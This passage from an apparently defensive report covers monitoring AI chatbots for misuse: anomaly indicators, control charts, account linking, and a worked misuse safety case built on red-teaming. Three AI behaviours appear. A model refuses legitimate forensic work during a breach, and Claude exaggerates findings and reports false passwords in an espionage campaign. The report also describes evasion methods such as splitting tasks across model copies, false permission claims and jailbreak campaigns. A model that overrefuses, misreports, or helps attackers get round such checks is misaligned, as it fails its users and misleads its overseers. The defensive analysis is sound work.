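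A false claim of permission is hard to block because so many users make the same claim truthfully. One workspace in the collection, which appears to belong to a legitimate researcher, listed the systems a client had authorized for testing, those off limits and the payment for each kind of flaw. The model helped produce more than 40 findings. A criminal could type a similar list. Nick Biasini of Talos told Axios that the models are "in a tough spot" because they have to support people who look for vulnerabilities for a living. Refusing legitimate security work also does harm. Cisco Talos' *The story behind the intelligence* reports that in July 2026 a cloud model refused to analyse forensic data for Hugging Face during a breach, which delayed the company's response.

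A classifier can't verify a user's claim of permission from the conversation alone, so the operator needs outside evidence. For example, the operator could ask users to prove they control a server by placing a code on it, or restrict riskier work to verified professionals. Red-team exercises should also include plain false claims of permission. A contest that pays only for universal jailbreaks gives testers little reason to measure how often an ordinary lie works.

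Talos and Anthropic disagree about how much skill an attacker still needs. Talos found that skill largely determined what attackers achieved, and that novices often got stuck once they had a basic tool. Anthropic's September threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), concludes that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers. Anthropic chose its most notable cases, which would leave out most novices who failed. But one of Talos's cases supports Anthropic's conclusion. A French-speaking attacker with modest programming skills used AI to build a system that collected data from 54 targets. So an operator shouldn't dismiss an account just because its prompts look amateurish.

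### A spying campaign detected by its persistence

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies. Anthropic, Claude's developer, detected the campaign in mid-September 2025. The attackers claimed that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. Their software split each intrusion into small technical tasks that looked legitimate on their own and gave these to separate copies of Claude. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work without human help.

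Anthropic says it eventually detected the attack because the activity was sustained. Its analysis also found several requests per second, a rate no person could have kept up by hand. Claude was taking in far more data than it wrote, a sign that it was analysing stolen material rather than explaining something. Anthropic doesn't say which measurement triggered detection.

The company spent the next ten days working out the extent of the campaign. It banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. Afterwards it improved its cyber classifiers and began prototyping systems to detect autonomous attacks earlier.

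Anthropic doesn't say when the campaign began, so outsiders can't tell how long the attackers worked unnoticed, and those ten days don't measure it. A handful of intrusions had succeeded, so monitoring failed to prevent some harm, even if it stopped other intrusions. Claude also slowed the attackers by exaggerating its findings and reporting passwords that didn't work, but an operator can't count on such errors as a safeguard.

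Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Its automated safeguards and investigators found the accounts, and it has since extended its probes to cover high-risk behaviour found in those cases. The count leaves out any accounts Anthropic didn't catch, so it can't be used to estimate d in the residual-risk formula.

### Eight indicators

An anomaly indicator is a measurement that may signal a new attack when it departs from its usual level. The table lists eight, based on these cases and the attacks described earlier. None of the sources measured how accurately these indicators identify attackers, so an unusual reading should lead to a check rather than an automatic ban.

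| Indicator | Baseline | Likely harmless cause | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many blocks on one account | Blocks per 1,000 requests for similar accounts | Security staff investigating a real breach | Read a sample and ask the customer about the work |
| A refusal, then an answer to a reworded request | Usual number per 10,000 conversations | The user clarified a badly worded question | Compare the requests and test the new wording if the aim is the same |
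| Near-identical prompts across accounts | Usual number of accounts sharing a long passage | A class assignment or a popular app's template | Put other harmful requests into the shared text on a test system |
| An output alert with no input alert | Usual share of output alerts | An innocent question with a sensitive answer | Read the whole exchange for a disguised request |
| Unusual encodings or languages | Usual mix for that product and region | Programming data or a launch in a new country | Decode or translate the text and run the classifiers again |
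| Very long conversations | Usual range of lengths for that product | A large coding project or a lonely user | Check the whole conversation, and offer help if the user is in distress |
| Clusters of new accounts | Usual sign-ups per payment card, network or device | A school or company joining together | Compare their prompts and verify identity or payment |
| Continuous activity at machine speed | Usual request rate for automated customers | A legitimate program running overnight | Check which outside systems the commands reach |

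Blocks per account is the easiest signal to count, but it includes only attempts that the safeguards noticed. Talos describes Hephaestus, a toolkit that divided break-ins among more than a dozen AI agents and used neutral wording. Talos found little or no sign of refusals, so an account running the toolkit might have had no blocks. In the traffic-flooding case, an alert based on refusals would have come after the model had written the tool. Operators therefore need some signals, such as request rate, that don't depend on a block.

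Shared wording is a useful signal when one group sends many requests. Google found more than 100,000 prompts in a campaign to make Gemini reveal its full reasoning. Anthropic describes a similar campaign by Alibaba, which inserted a fixed instruction into every request. Both were attempts to collect material for training other models, but a group reusing a jailbreak for another purpose could leave the same pattern.

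Attackers may also reveal themselves while looking for a technique that works. Another AI developer sent Claude more than 12,000 requests, each with a different method of extracting its reasoning. Most failed, but the developer used the successful ones in a larger campaign. An operator that spotted the test run could have blocked the successful methods before the main campaign began. Searching for near-identical prompts might miss such a run because the wording varies, but counting refusals could catch it.

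Conversation length matters because safeguards can weaken as an exchange continues. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) gives the example of a user who mentions suicide. ChatGPT might first suggest a hotline but, after many messages, give an answer that its safeguards should prevent. This user isn't an attacker, but an attacker could exploit the same weakness by deliberately prolonging a conversation.

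The statement is now an outdated guide to how often this happens. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that an October update reduced unsatisfactory answers by 65% to 80%. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*, OpenAI put the updated model's reliability in long, difficult conversations at over 95%. OpenAI later added summaries of safety-related context, which improved GPT-5.5 Instant's safe-response performance by 52% in cases of harm to others and 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm. An operator can measure how much of the problem remains in its own chatbot by making the same forbidden request at the start of a conversation, after 50 messages and after 200, then comparing the refusal rates.

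### Baselines and control limits

Any indicator varies from week to week, so an operator needs a rule for deciding when a change deserves attention. A common rule is to investigate when the indicator crosses a control limit, set three standard deviations from the baseline mean. The standard deviation, s, measures how much the weekly figures usually vary.

Suppose a coding assistant has 100,000 conversations a week, and its operator counts refusals followed by an answer to a reworded request. Over eight quiet weeks, the numbers per 10,000 conversations are 41, 38, 44, 40, 37, 43, 39 and 38. The mean is 40 and s is about 2.5, so the control limits are

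mean ± 3s = 40 ± 7.5

or 32.5 and 47.5. The next four weeks produce these invented figures:

| Week | Events per 10,000 conversations | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 42 | None |
| 10 | 46 | None |
| 11 | 54 | Read a sample of the conversations |
| 12 | 63 | Continue the investigation and look for shared wording |

The sample in week 11 might contain a new jailbreak, or it might show that a confusing refusal message is making ordinary users rephrase harmless questions. An operator can't tell which from the control limit.

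The operator should calculate s from the weekly figures rather than assume events are independent. With 400 independent events a week, s would be √400 = 20 events, or 2 per 10,000 conversations. The real value is usually larger because one persistent user can produce many events.

Eight weeks is also a short baseline. Weekly figures that follow a normal distribution will fall outside the limits by chance about once in 370 weeks if the operator knows the true mean and spread. With limits estimated from eight weeks, this happens about once in 40 weeks. An operator with eight indicators, four products and ten languages has 320 charts and would get about eight false alarms a week instead of one. Until the operator has more data, it could set the limits nearly five standard deviations from the mean. The upper limit in the example would then be about 52, and week 11 would still exceed it.

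Separate charts for each product and language are worth some extra false alarms. Suppose 2,000 of the assistant's weekly conversations are in Portuguese and normally include eight of these events. A jailbreak spreads among Portuguese speakers and triples the number to 24. The assistant's overall rate rises only from 40 to 41.6, well inside the limits. A chart for Portuguese alone would have an upper limit of about 19, so the operator would notice the increase.

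A slow increase may never cross a limit, so operators can also investigate when an indicator stays above its mean for eight weeks in a row. If each week is equally likely to fall above or below the mean, the chance of this happening in any given eight weeks is 1 in 256.

An operator needs to reset the baseline after each change to the model or filters. Claude Fable 5's July classifier blocked extra harmless coding requests, which could have looked like a wave of attacks when compared with a June baseline. An operator can avoid this mistake by running the old and new filters on the same conversations for a week. If the old filter flags 400 conversations and the new one flags 600, the new baseline for flags is 1.5 times the old.

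That method doesn't work for refusals followed by rewording, because users rephrase only when the filter actually blocks them. The operator could instead give the new filter to a random tenth of users first and compare them with the rest. The operator should also keep the old chart, because if the filter changed during an attack, a baseline built only from the following weeks could count the attack as normal traffic.

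### When alerts fall

A fall in alerts can mean that attackers have given up or that the detector has stopped noticing them. If N is the number of attacks and t the share that the detector catches, then

alerts = N × t + false alerts

Halving N or halving t has the same effect on the number of real alerts, so the operator can't tell from the weekly total which has happened.

Anthropic's threat report says the company found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable or Mythos models through August 2026, and that their safeguards greatly reduce harmful use. The finding could mean that the safeguards worked or that attacks went undetected, and the public had used Fable 5 for only about two months. But there is some direct evidence that the safeguards drove people away. Employees of Zhipu, a Chinese AI developer, tried to extract Fable's hacking abilities, gave up, and switched to an older Claude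 model and another company's model because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker.

Planted test prompts can help separate the explanations. The operator sends known attacks through ordinary-looking accounts and counts how many the detector flags. If it normally catches 180 of 200, random variation would rarely take the number below 167. A result of 96 would then mean the detector has become worse, while 176 would mean it still works on those attacks.

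Because attackers switch techniques, the planted set should also contain new ones from red-team exercises and outside reports.

| Old planted attacks | New planted attacks | Most likely reason for the fall in alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Caught as usual | Caught as usual | Fewer attacks, or a technique unlike any in the test |
| Caught as usual | Mostly missed | Attackers changed technique |
| Mostly missed | Mostly missed | A fault in the detector, perhaps after an update |

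The operator should keep these test prompts out of the weekly totals and the detector's training data. Otherwise the detector may learn to recognise them and get worse at detecting real attacks.

Operators can also compare their own alerts with outside reports of attacks. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned on November 24 that AI-assisted attacks had risen since September. The agency linked the attacks' low cost to hacking frameworks combined with cheap open models or illegal resellers of model access. A fall in an operator's cyber alerts that autumn wouldn't show that attackers had lost interest in AI, because they may have moved to open-weight models, which they can run without sending the developer any traffic.

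The agency also described the current frameworks as noisy and easy to detect, though future ones may be stealthier. This noise appears on the victim's network, where a chatbot operator may not see it. Defenders who find an AI-assisted attack can tell the model's developer which accounts or prompts were involved.

### Linking conversations and accounts

Monitoring across conversations can combine several weak signs into a strong one. Suppose one account in 10,000 belongs to an attacker, and a particular network scan appears in 20% of attackers' sessions but only 2% of other people's. If the sessions are independent, each one with such a scan multiplies the odds that the user is an attacker by ten. The probability is about 0.1% after one such session, 9% after three, and 50% after four.

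Repeated signals from one account often aren't independent. A legitimate security tester may scan networks every day, and a calculation that assumes independence would soon misclassify that person as a criminal. The targets can be better evidence. A tester usually has a limited list of clients, while the French-speaking attacker in Talos's study had a list of 9,180 unrelated hosts. An operator could count unrelated targets per account and ask for proof of authorization when the number is unusually high.

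Splitting work over accounts defeats monitoring that looks at each account separately. If the four suspicious sessions came from four accounts, each would still have only a 0.1% probability of belonging to an attacker. Anthropic reports that the Chinese developer Moonshot sent Claude almost 300,000 customer requests in ten days through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. If it spread them evenly, each account made fewer than six requests a day, which is an ordinary level of use.

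An operator can find such a network by linking accounts that share payment details, internet addresses or long passages of text, but banning them may help only briefly. After Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another pool. Some of Alibaba's accounts also seemed to carry requests for other companies, so traffic from linked accounts may come from a reseller's many customers rather than one person.

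An attacker who steals an API key, the code that lets a customer's software use a model, can send requests in the customer's name. One hacktivist in the report rotated between stolen keys for a month, mixing the attacks with the real owners' traffic. In another case, criminals used a stolen key for about three weeks. A sudden change in an account's language, working hours or type of task may reveal the theft. The operator should then warn the owner and replace the key, because banning the account would punish the victim.

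Sometimes nothing in a conversation shows that it is harmful. Anthropic found a group of dating apps in which Claude played thousands of invented people and sent about 2.36 million messages in two weeks. The instructions looked like those of an ordinary companion app, and the deception wasn't visible in any single exchange. To recognise the fraud, Anthropic needed to know how the operation used the conversations and what it told its customers.

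### Privacy and deleted logs

Linking conversations also makes monitoring more intrusive. Someone's chats together can reveal much more about their health, work and relationships than a single conversation. Investigators may also see information from people who never chose to use the chatbot. For example, Moonshot's customers thought they were talking to its Kimi model, but the company sent some of their requests to Claude. Anthropic found internal code and working passwords from several Chinese companies in those requests.

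Operators can match their response to the harm involved. In its August 2025 statement, OpenAI said it sent conversations about plans to harm others to a small review team, which could ban the account and refer an imminent threat to the police. It said it did not refer self-harm cases, given how private ChatGPT conversations are. For less urgent signals, an operator could have software count patterns and let staff read the text only after an account crosses a threshold.

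Deleting logs protects users but limits how far back an investigator can look. Under Anthropic's 30-day retention for Fable 5, someone who makes one suspicious request every five weeks never has two in the log at once. An operator could delete the text but keep monthly counts of blocks and fingerprints of long repeated passages. These records would still need privacy protection if they remained linked to a person. They would also be less useful than full logs when someone reports a new jailbreak. The operator could find earlier uses of a passage it had fingerprinted, but it could not search the deleted conversations for a technique it didn't know about at the time.

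## From test results to a running estimate of risk: a worked safety case

An operator can test its safeguards, collect outside reports and watch its traffic, and still not know whether its chatbot is safe enough to keep running. A universal jailbreak found in six hours is a warning, but the operator can't tell from that time how much harm to expect. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) adds that red-team exercises end as soon as harmful content appears, and that reports on them rarely measure what the same people could have done with ordinary tools such as web search.

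*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to get from test results to a decision. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. This one concerns a hypothetical developer's AI assistant. Half of the paper's six authors work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), whose *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents the example as one possible way to use safeguard tests in decisions about release and access.

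The developer sets a limit on expected harm, measured for example in deaths or money per year, and argues that the assistant adds less than that. It must show that the assistant could exceed the limit only by helping novices along one known route to harm, that the safeguards keep this help small enough, and that the safeguards will stay in place for as long as the assistant is available. Here, a novice is someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000, and an attempt is more than two weeks of work towards large-scale harm.

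### Measuring the effort of getting past the safeguards

Experts on the threat first write a set of harmful requests covering each stage of the route, in roughly the proportions a real attacker would need. The people who build the safeguards don't see the set, so they can't tune the safeguards to it. If the real requests are too dangerous for testers to see, the developer can substitute milder ones, but must then show that the safeguards block them as thoroughly as the real ones.

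Red-teamers then try to get the requests answered. Each answer gets a score from 0 to 1, where 1 means as helpful as the same model's answer without safeguards. Red-teamers may reword a request, split it up or start with the easiest request, and they learn their score after each submission. A real novice needs the answers in a useful order and gets no score, so the test should make the safeguards look weaker than they are.

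The result is a curve for each tester that relates hours spent to requests fulfilled. The curve contains more information than a single time-to-jailbreak. A tester who finds a reusable technique fulfils no requests for days and then fulfils them quickly, while one who needs a new trick for every request makes slow, steady progress.

A test on accounts exempt from bans doesn't measure how much a ban would slow a real attacker, so the safety case accounts for bans separately. Testers keep their accounts, but the developer tells them when it would have banned them and adds hours to their time. A second red team works out how many hours to add by trying to get new accounts past the identity checks. Experts then adjust the figure for illegal methods that the testers can't use.

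Patching causes a similar problem. The hypothetical developer retrains its models every 24 hours on newly discovered jailbreaks. A tester with a fresh jailbreak could complete the whole request set before the next update, whereas experts judge that a novice could use only about three answers a day. During the test, the developer therefore patches after every three fulfilled requests or every 24 hours, whichever comes first.

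### From effort to expected harm

The uplift model turns these curves into an estimate of harm. For any version of the assistant, the expected harm per year is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts per year and D the average harm from a successful one. The function p(t) gives the chance of success for an attacker who spends time t, and f(t) describes how much time attackers are willing to spend. The integral is simply the average chance of success over all attackers. The uplift is the harm expected with the guarded assistant minus the harm expected with no assistant at all:

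U = R(guarded) − R(none)

Experts estimate a, D, f(t) and the chance of success without an assistant. They also use tests of the model's dangerous capabilities to estimate the chance of success with an unguarded assistant. The red-team results come in through one further equation:

p_guarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unguarded(r/Q)

Q is the number of harmful requests an attacker would make per week if nothing were blocked, so r/Q is the time needed to work through r requests. E(r) is the extra time spent evading the safeguards. The equation assumes that safeguards make r answers take longer to get but don't change how useful they are.

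Clymer and colleagues give no worked figures, so the following numbers are invented. Suppose there are 20 attempts a year, a success causes 1,000 units of harm, and the developer's limit is an uplift of 100 units a year. With an unguarded assistant, an attacker would make ten requests in a 40-hour week, or one every four hours. Red-teamers need an average of nine more hours per request to get past the safeguards. They would also lose an account after every five requests, and a new one takes 15 hours to obtain, which adds three hours per request. Each request then takes 16 hours instead of four, so the whole project takes four times as long.

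| Time the attacker will spend | Share of attackers | Success with no assistant | Success with unguarded assistant | Success with guarded assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 weeks | 60% | 0.1% | 2% | 0.2% |
| 16 weeks | 30% | 0.3% | 5% | 0.6% |
| 32 weeks | 10% | 1% | 10% | 2% |
| Average | | 0.25% | 3.7% | 0.5% |
| Expected harm per year | | 50 units | 740 units | 100 units |

The last column comes from the slowdown. Someone using the guarded assistant for eight weeks gets as far as someone using the unguarded one for two weeks, and the experts in this example estimate a 0.2% chance of success for the latter. Similarly, 16 weeks with the guarded assistant are equivalent to four with the unguarded one, and 32 are equivalent to eight. The uplift is 100 − 50 = 50 units, so the developer can release the assistant. Without safeguards the uplift would be 690.

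Now suppose a new jailbreak cuts the evasion time from 12 hours per request to four. Projects then go half as fast as they would without safeguards, the average chance of success rises to 1.46%, and the uplift reaches 242 units. The uplift grows almost fivefold when evasion time falls by two-thirds because many more attackers get far enough before they give up.

Averaging the testers' times can also understate the risk. Suppose nine testers in ten need 12 hours per request and the tenth has a jailbreak that takes almost no time. The average is about 11 hours, which gives an uplift of about 65 units. But if the testers represent the attackers, the developer should calculate the uplift for each kind of tester and then average the results, which gives 114 units and exceeds the limit. Clymer and colleagues allow for this by treating E(r) as a distribution instead of a single figure.

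The model resembles the residual-risk formula, with *a* in place of *N* and *D* in place of *h*, but each attempt is a project lasting weeks instead of one prompt. It also subtracts the harm that would happen without the assistant. If evasion takes very long, the result can be a negative uplift. The developer should treat this as zero, because attackers would stop using an assistant that slowed them down.

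### Three policies and a month to react

The safety case commits the developer to three policies. The developer tests the assistant before release and doesn't release it if the estimated risk is over the limit. It keeps testing while the assistant is in use. If a test predicts that the risk will exceed the limit, the developer strengthens the safeguards within one month or, in an extreme case, restricts access.

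Testing after release is more demanding than repeating the first exercise. Red-teamers may search for months, look for jailbreaks on social media, and spend as much on black-market jailbreaks as a novice could. The developer also pays people who report jailbreaks and buys any on the black market that a novice could afford.

The month is a placeholder for however long the developer conservatively expects to need. To check whether it is short enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated a deployment in which attackers start at random times and a universal jailbreak suddenly makes the safeguards useless. Attackers who are partway through keep their progress and continue at the pace they would have without safeguards. In the example above, suppose an attacker willing to spend 32 weeks gets the jailbreak after 16. They have made four weeks' worth of progress and can add 16 more, which raises their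 chance of success from 2% to about 6%.

Because such projects take time, the risk climbs gradually. In the simulation, it took three months to cross the limit, so a one-month response is fast enough if the developer notices the jailbreak within the first two months. The three-month figure depends on the example settings, so a developer would have to run the simulation with its own.

Some harms happen too fast for this argument to cover. A hacker with a working jailbreak might finish an attack in days, and Clymer and colleagues leave such threats as an open question. A fix may also fail to bring the risk back down, as happened with OpenAI's repeated repairs to GPT-5.6. The third policy then requires the developer to restrict access, which is expensive. The safety case's only evidence that the developer would do so is its own written policy. An outside body with the power to check compliance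 would make that part of the argument much stronger.

### How long a flaw waits for the next exercise

How soon a developer notices a new jailbreak depends partly on how often it tests. Suppose it holds a short exercise every T days, a flaw appears on a random date, and each exercise has the same chance p of finding it. The next exercise is on average T/2 days away. If that one misses the flaw, the developer waits another T days for each further try. When the tries are independent, finding the flaw takes 1/p exercises on average, so the average wait is

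W = T/2 + (1/p − 1) × T = T(1/p − 1/2)

With p = 0.5, the wait is 135 days for exercises every 90 days and 45 days for exercises every 30 days. The exposure window also includes the time F that it takes to fix the flaw:

Exposure window = T(1/p − 1/2) + F

If a fix takes 30 days, the averages become 165 and 75 days.

Averages can hide how often the wait is too long. In the simulation, the developer had about 61 days to notice the jailbreak. Exercises every 90 days would find it by then in only 34% of cases, and exercises every 30 days in about 75%. This supports Clymer and colleagues' view that testing should be continuous, perhaps through a bug bounty, instead of periodic.

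A bounty can provide much of the benefit of extra exercises. Suppose outsiders would take 90 days on average to report the flaw if nobody else found it, with the same chance of a report each day. Adding the bounty to an exercise every 90 days then cuts the average wait from 135 days to about 55, close to the 45 days for monthly exercises alone.

The timing of exercises also matters, because a new release often introduces new flaws. If the operator releases a model the day after an exercise, the first chance to find those flaws is T days away, and the average wait rises to T/p, or 180 days in the quarterly example. If the operator holds the same number of exercises per year but schedules one just before the release, it has a 50% chance of finding a given flaw before any user can, and the average wait falls to 90 days.

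### When a different team helps more than another date

As p approaches zero, 1/p grows without limit, and if p is zero, an operator could test every day and never find the flaw. In the bounty on Anthropic's two-stage classifiers, p may have been close to zero, since participants missed universal jailbreaks that outside experts found.

When p, the chance that an exercise finds a flaw, is small but above zero, raising it usually helps more than testing more often. A team with a 5% chance would take an average of 1,755 days to find the flaw with quarterly exercises and 585 days with monthly ones. A team with a 50% chance would take an average of 135 days with quarterly exercises.

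The assumption of independent tries is also optimistic, because a team that missed a flaw in March will probably miss it in June if it uses the same methods. Suppose that in each exercise a team has a 90% chance of finding each flaw in one half of the total and a 10% chance of finding each flaw in the other half. Its average is still 50%, but flaws in the second half take ten exercises to find on average. If a second team with the opposite strengths also takes part in each exercise, every flaw has at least a 90% chance of being found each time.

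| Invented example | Average wait |
|---|---|
| Every 90 days, each flaw has a 50% chance | 135 days |
| Every 90 days, same team, chances of 90% and 10% | 455 days |
| Every 30 days, same team, chances of 90% and 10% | 152 days |
| Every 90 days, alternating two teams with opposite strengths | 103 days |

Alternating the two teams every quarter works better than bringing the same team back every month, with a third as many exercises. Real teams will overlap more in the flaws they find, so the gain will usually be smaller. An operator can check for overlap by comparing each team's findings, and can try to reduce it by changing methods as well as people, for example from manual attacks to an automated search or from single questions to long agentic tasks.

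With a fixed budget, more frequent exercises have to be shorter. Suppose one week of testing has a 30% chance of finding a certain flaw. If each week is equally productive, three weeks have a 66% chance. Twelve one-week exercises a year then take an average of 85 days to find the flaw, and four three-week exercises take 92, so the two schedules perform about equally well. But if testers need two weeks to build their tools, a one-week exercise may miss every flaw that requires those tools. AISI's automated attack of February 2026 took months to develop, and a series of separate one-week exercises probably would not have produced it.

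A reasonable plan therefore combines frequent automated tests of known attacks with longer, less frequent exercises by rotating teams, and keeps a bounty open between exercises. The operator can estimate p by planting a few flaws in a test copy of the system and counting how many the team finds. Planted flaws will probably be easier to find than real ones, so the estimate is likely to be too high.

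### Events that should trigger an extra test

The model may change, or someone may publish a new attack, between scheduled red-team exercises. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) said more research was needed on when and how developers should update a safety case after release. AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends planning regular reassessments even when the safeguards are sufficient at release, because new jailbreaks can make them insufficient later.

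Because a safety case divides its argument into parts, an operator can ask which part an event weakens and test that part first.

| Event | What it may weaken | What to test first |
|---|---|---|
| A new model | The estimates of what an unguarded attacker could achieve, and all the effort curves | The full request set, before release |
| A changed filter | The match between the safeguards tested and those in use | Old jailbreaks, then new ones aimed at the change |
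| A new tool, such as web search | The request set, which may lack tasks that the tool makes possible | New requests that use the tool |
| A published attack | The effort curves, because novices can now copy the attack | The attack and variations on it |
| An indicator out of range with no harmless explanation | The assumption that the testers know the attacks now in use | The suspicious technique, with other requests |

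Small updates belong in the first row too, because a new version can be easier to break than the old one. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* recommends judging safeguards separately for each major way of offering a model, because the same model may have different protections on different platforms. A new access tier is therefore another reason to test.

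The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code published in July 2025 for developers of the most advanced models, contains a similar list. A developer that signs the code agrees to update its risk report when it has reason to think its case for acceptable risk no longer holds. The listed reasons include new tools, changes in how the model is used, serious incidents, near misses, and developments that make earlier tests a poor guide to real use. If the developer makes the change itself, it must finish the reassessment before releasing the change.

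For its most capable models, a signatory also updates the report at least every six months, with some exceptions, including one for models whose capabilities, tendencies and access to tools haven't changed. That exception makes sense for tests of what a model can do, but not for tests of its safeguards, because attackers keep learning while the model stays the same. A striking new jailbreak should still trigger an update under the code's other provisions, but a gradual improvement in attackers' methods might not. Operators should therefore set a maximum interval between safeguard tests, even for an unchanged model.

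An extra test need not be a full exercise. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from before February 2025, describes three tiers. Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. If they find something worrying, the institute spends one to two weeks on tests that include manual work and new attacks. The most thorough tier, with full expert red-teaming, can take several weeks. AISI acknowledges that nobody knows how reliably the quick tests predict the results of the slow ones. FAR.AI's zeros for GPT-5.6 suggest that quick tests can miss a great deal, since AISI's testers found universal jailbreaks in the same model. After an attack that adapts to the target's answers is published, an operator should go straight to expert red-teaming.

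### Expert guesses as inputs

Much of the uplift model depends on judgement. No experiment can measure how many people will attempt a catastrophic attack next year or how long they will persist, so experts have to guess, and the accuracy of the result depends on their guesses.

Researchers can make the guessing more careful. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses a procedure meant to reduce overconfidence, in which experts investigate a question, discuss it and give a best guess with a range before the researchers combine the answers. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies this approach to hacking. Nine cybersecurity experts took part in estimating how much AI helps attackers. The researchers then ran simulations that drew values from the experts' ranges, which produced a spread of possible outcomes instead of one number.

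Experts can still badly misjudge how much a model helps a novice, which is the quantity that matters most here. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the results of a trial with 153 novices. The novices had eight weeks to complete three laboratory tasks. One group had only the internet, and the other could also use language models from mid-2025, some without their biological safeguards. The median forecast was that 27% of the novices with language models would complete all three. The actual figure was 5.2%, compared with 6.6% of those without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Virologists predicted 40%, which was further off than the forecasts of biosecurity experts or superforecasters (people chosen for their record of accurate predictions).

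An error in that direction makes a safety case too cautious, but experts have also underestimated AI. In a survey described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, most participants expected that AI would not match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025. This is compatible with the trial's result, because answering questions about an experiment is different from carrying one out. A developer therefore can't correct its experts' estimates by moving them all in the same direction. The trial is also a weak guide to the much more capable models of late 2026.

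In the same survey, the median expert put the annual risk of a large human-caused epidemic at 0.3%, rising to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. With protection against jailbreaks and mandatory screening of DNA orders, the estimate fell to 0.4%. The experts judged both measures together, so the figure doesn't isolate the effect of preventing jailbreaks.

Even careful risk estimates can have very wide ranges. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, built a six-part model of lone attackers and estimated that a certain level of AI help, with no further safeguards, would raise the annual chance of an epidemic from 0.15% to 1.0%. The 90% range around the second figure runs from 0.15%, the same as the central estimate without that help, to 13%. A developer whose risk limit fell within that range could defend either deploying the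 model or withholding it.

Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their model is a toy model with very uncertain inputs, and they recommend choosing cautious values. They also warn that too much caution would produce false alarms and burden companies needlessly. In the worked example, 60 attempts a year instead of 20 would raise the uplift to 150 units, and the developer could not release the assistant even though its safeguards were the same.

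Changes in the estimate are more reliable than its level. The jailbreak that cut evasion time to four hours multiplied the uplift by nearly five, whether there are 20 attempts or 60 and whatever the value of D, because both cancel out of the ratio. The ratio still depends on the estimated chances of success and on attackers' patience, but it involves fewer guesses than the total. A developer can therefore have some confidence that its risk has risen sharply while remaining very unsure how high it is. That is enough to justify an urgent fix, but it doesn't prove that the risk was acceptable before the jailbreak.

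### Testers who don't resemble attackers

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) notes that red-team results depend on who takes part, how long they have and which tasks they get. In the safety case, the developer chooses testers who are better than novices, so that any resulting error should overstate the risk from novices. It hires contractors for their skill at evading safeguards, pays them a bonus for success and drops those who do much worse than the rest. None may own shares in the company, since a shareholder might prefer the safeguards to pass.

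These rules should make the average tester more dangerous than the average novice. But the most skilled of millions of users may still be better than the testers, and may publish a jailbreak that any novice can copy. Letting testers search for published jailbreaks accounts for part of this risk, but only after publication. The estimate of how much a ban hinders attackers may also be too high. An attacker with a stolen API key doesn't need to pass an identity check, and the experts who adjust this estimate for illegal methods have little data on how easy such keys are to get.

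The safety case also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use. In 2025 Clymer and colleagues thought this was reasonable, partly because language models didn't seem able to deceive their testers reliably enough. A developer would have to reassess this for each new model.

### Attackers who aren't novices

The focus on novices was easier to defend when the paper appeared in May 2025. Skilled groups could already do much of what a model might teach them, so the greatest added danger seemed to come from novices. By June 2026, Anthropic had concluded that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. For a model like that, the claim that only novices matter is false, so the argument fails at its first step no matter how well the safeguards work.

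The model also fits agents poorly, because it assumes that an attacker needs a fixed number of answers per day and gains little from more. That assumption suits someone who has to go to a laboratory between questions, but not someone whose coding tool takes thousands of actions in two sessions.

Developers can adapt the method by writing a separate case for each kind of attacker, as Righetti recommends for threats other than the lone terrorist. A case for professional hackers would need long agentic tasks in its request set and testers at least as skilled as those hackers. The developer would also need to react within hours or days, which monthly exercises and a one-month deadline for fixes don't allow. Against these attackers, the developer has to rely more on blocking high-risk work by default and giving access only to people whose identity it has checked.

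## Businesses that run a chatbot on another company's model

Most businesses with a chatbot didn't train the model behind it. A bank or shop usually pays a developer such as OpenAI or Google for access, and often pays another company for the software that connects the model to its website. People who attack a shop's chatbot are more likely to want a discount, a funny screenshot or access to someone else's account than help making a weapon.

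### What the business controls

The business writes the model's standing instructions and chooses which documents and tools the model can use, such as a tool that issues refunds. It can also add its own filters and keep logs. It doesn't control how the developer trains the model, what the developer's classifiers block or when either changes.

In Anthropic's tests, Claude Fable 5.1 gave objectionable answers to plain harmful requests about 11 times as often with no operator instructions as with the instructions Anthropic uses on its own chat site. A business that connects to the same model with a one-line instruction may be running a chatbot that is much less resistant to harmful requests than the product its staff tried.

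A business also depends on decisions it has no part in. A shop whose chatbot ran on Fable 5 would have lost the model for almost three weeks in June 2026 and got it back with a different classifier. Some of its customers might also have received answers from the older model that handles blocked requests, which the shop might never have tested. Some developers let businesses stay on a fixed version of a model, but the classifiers around that version can still change.

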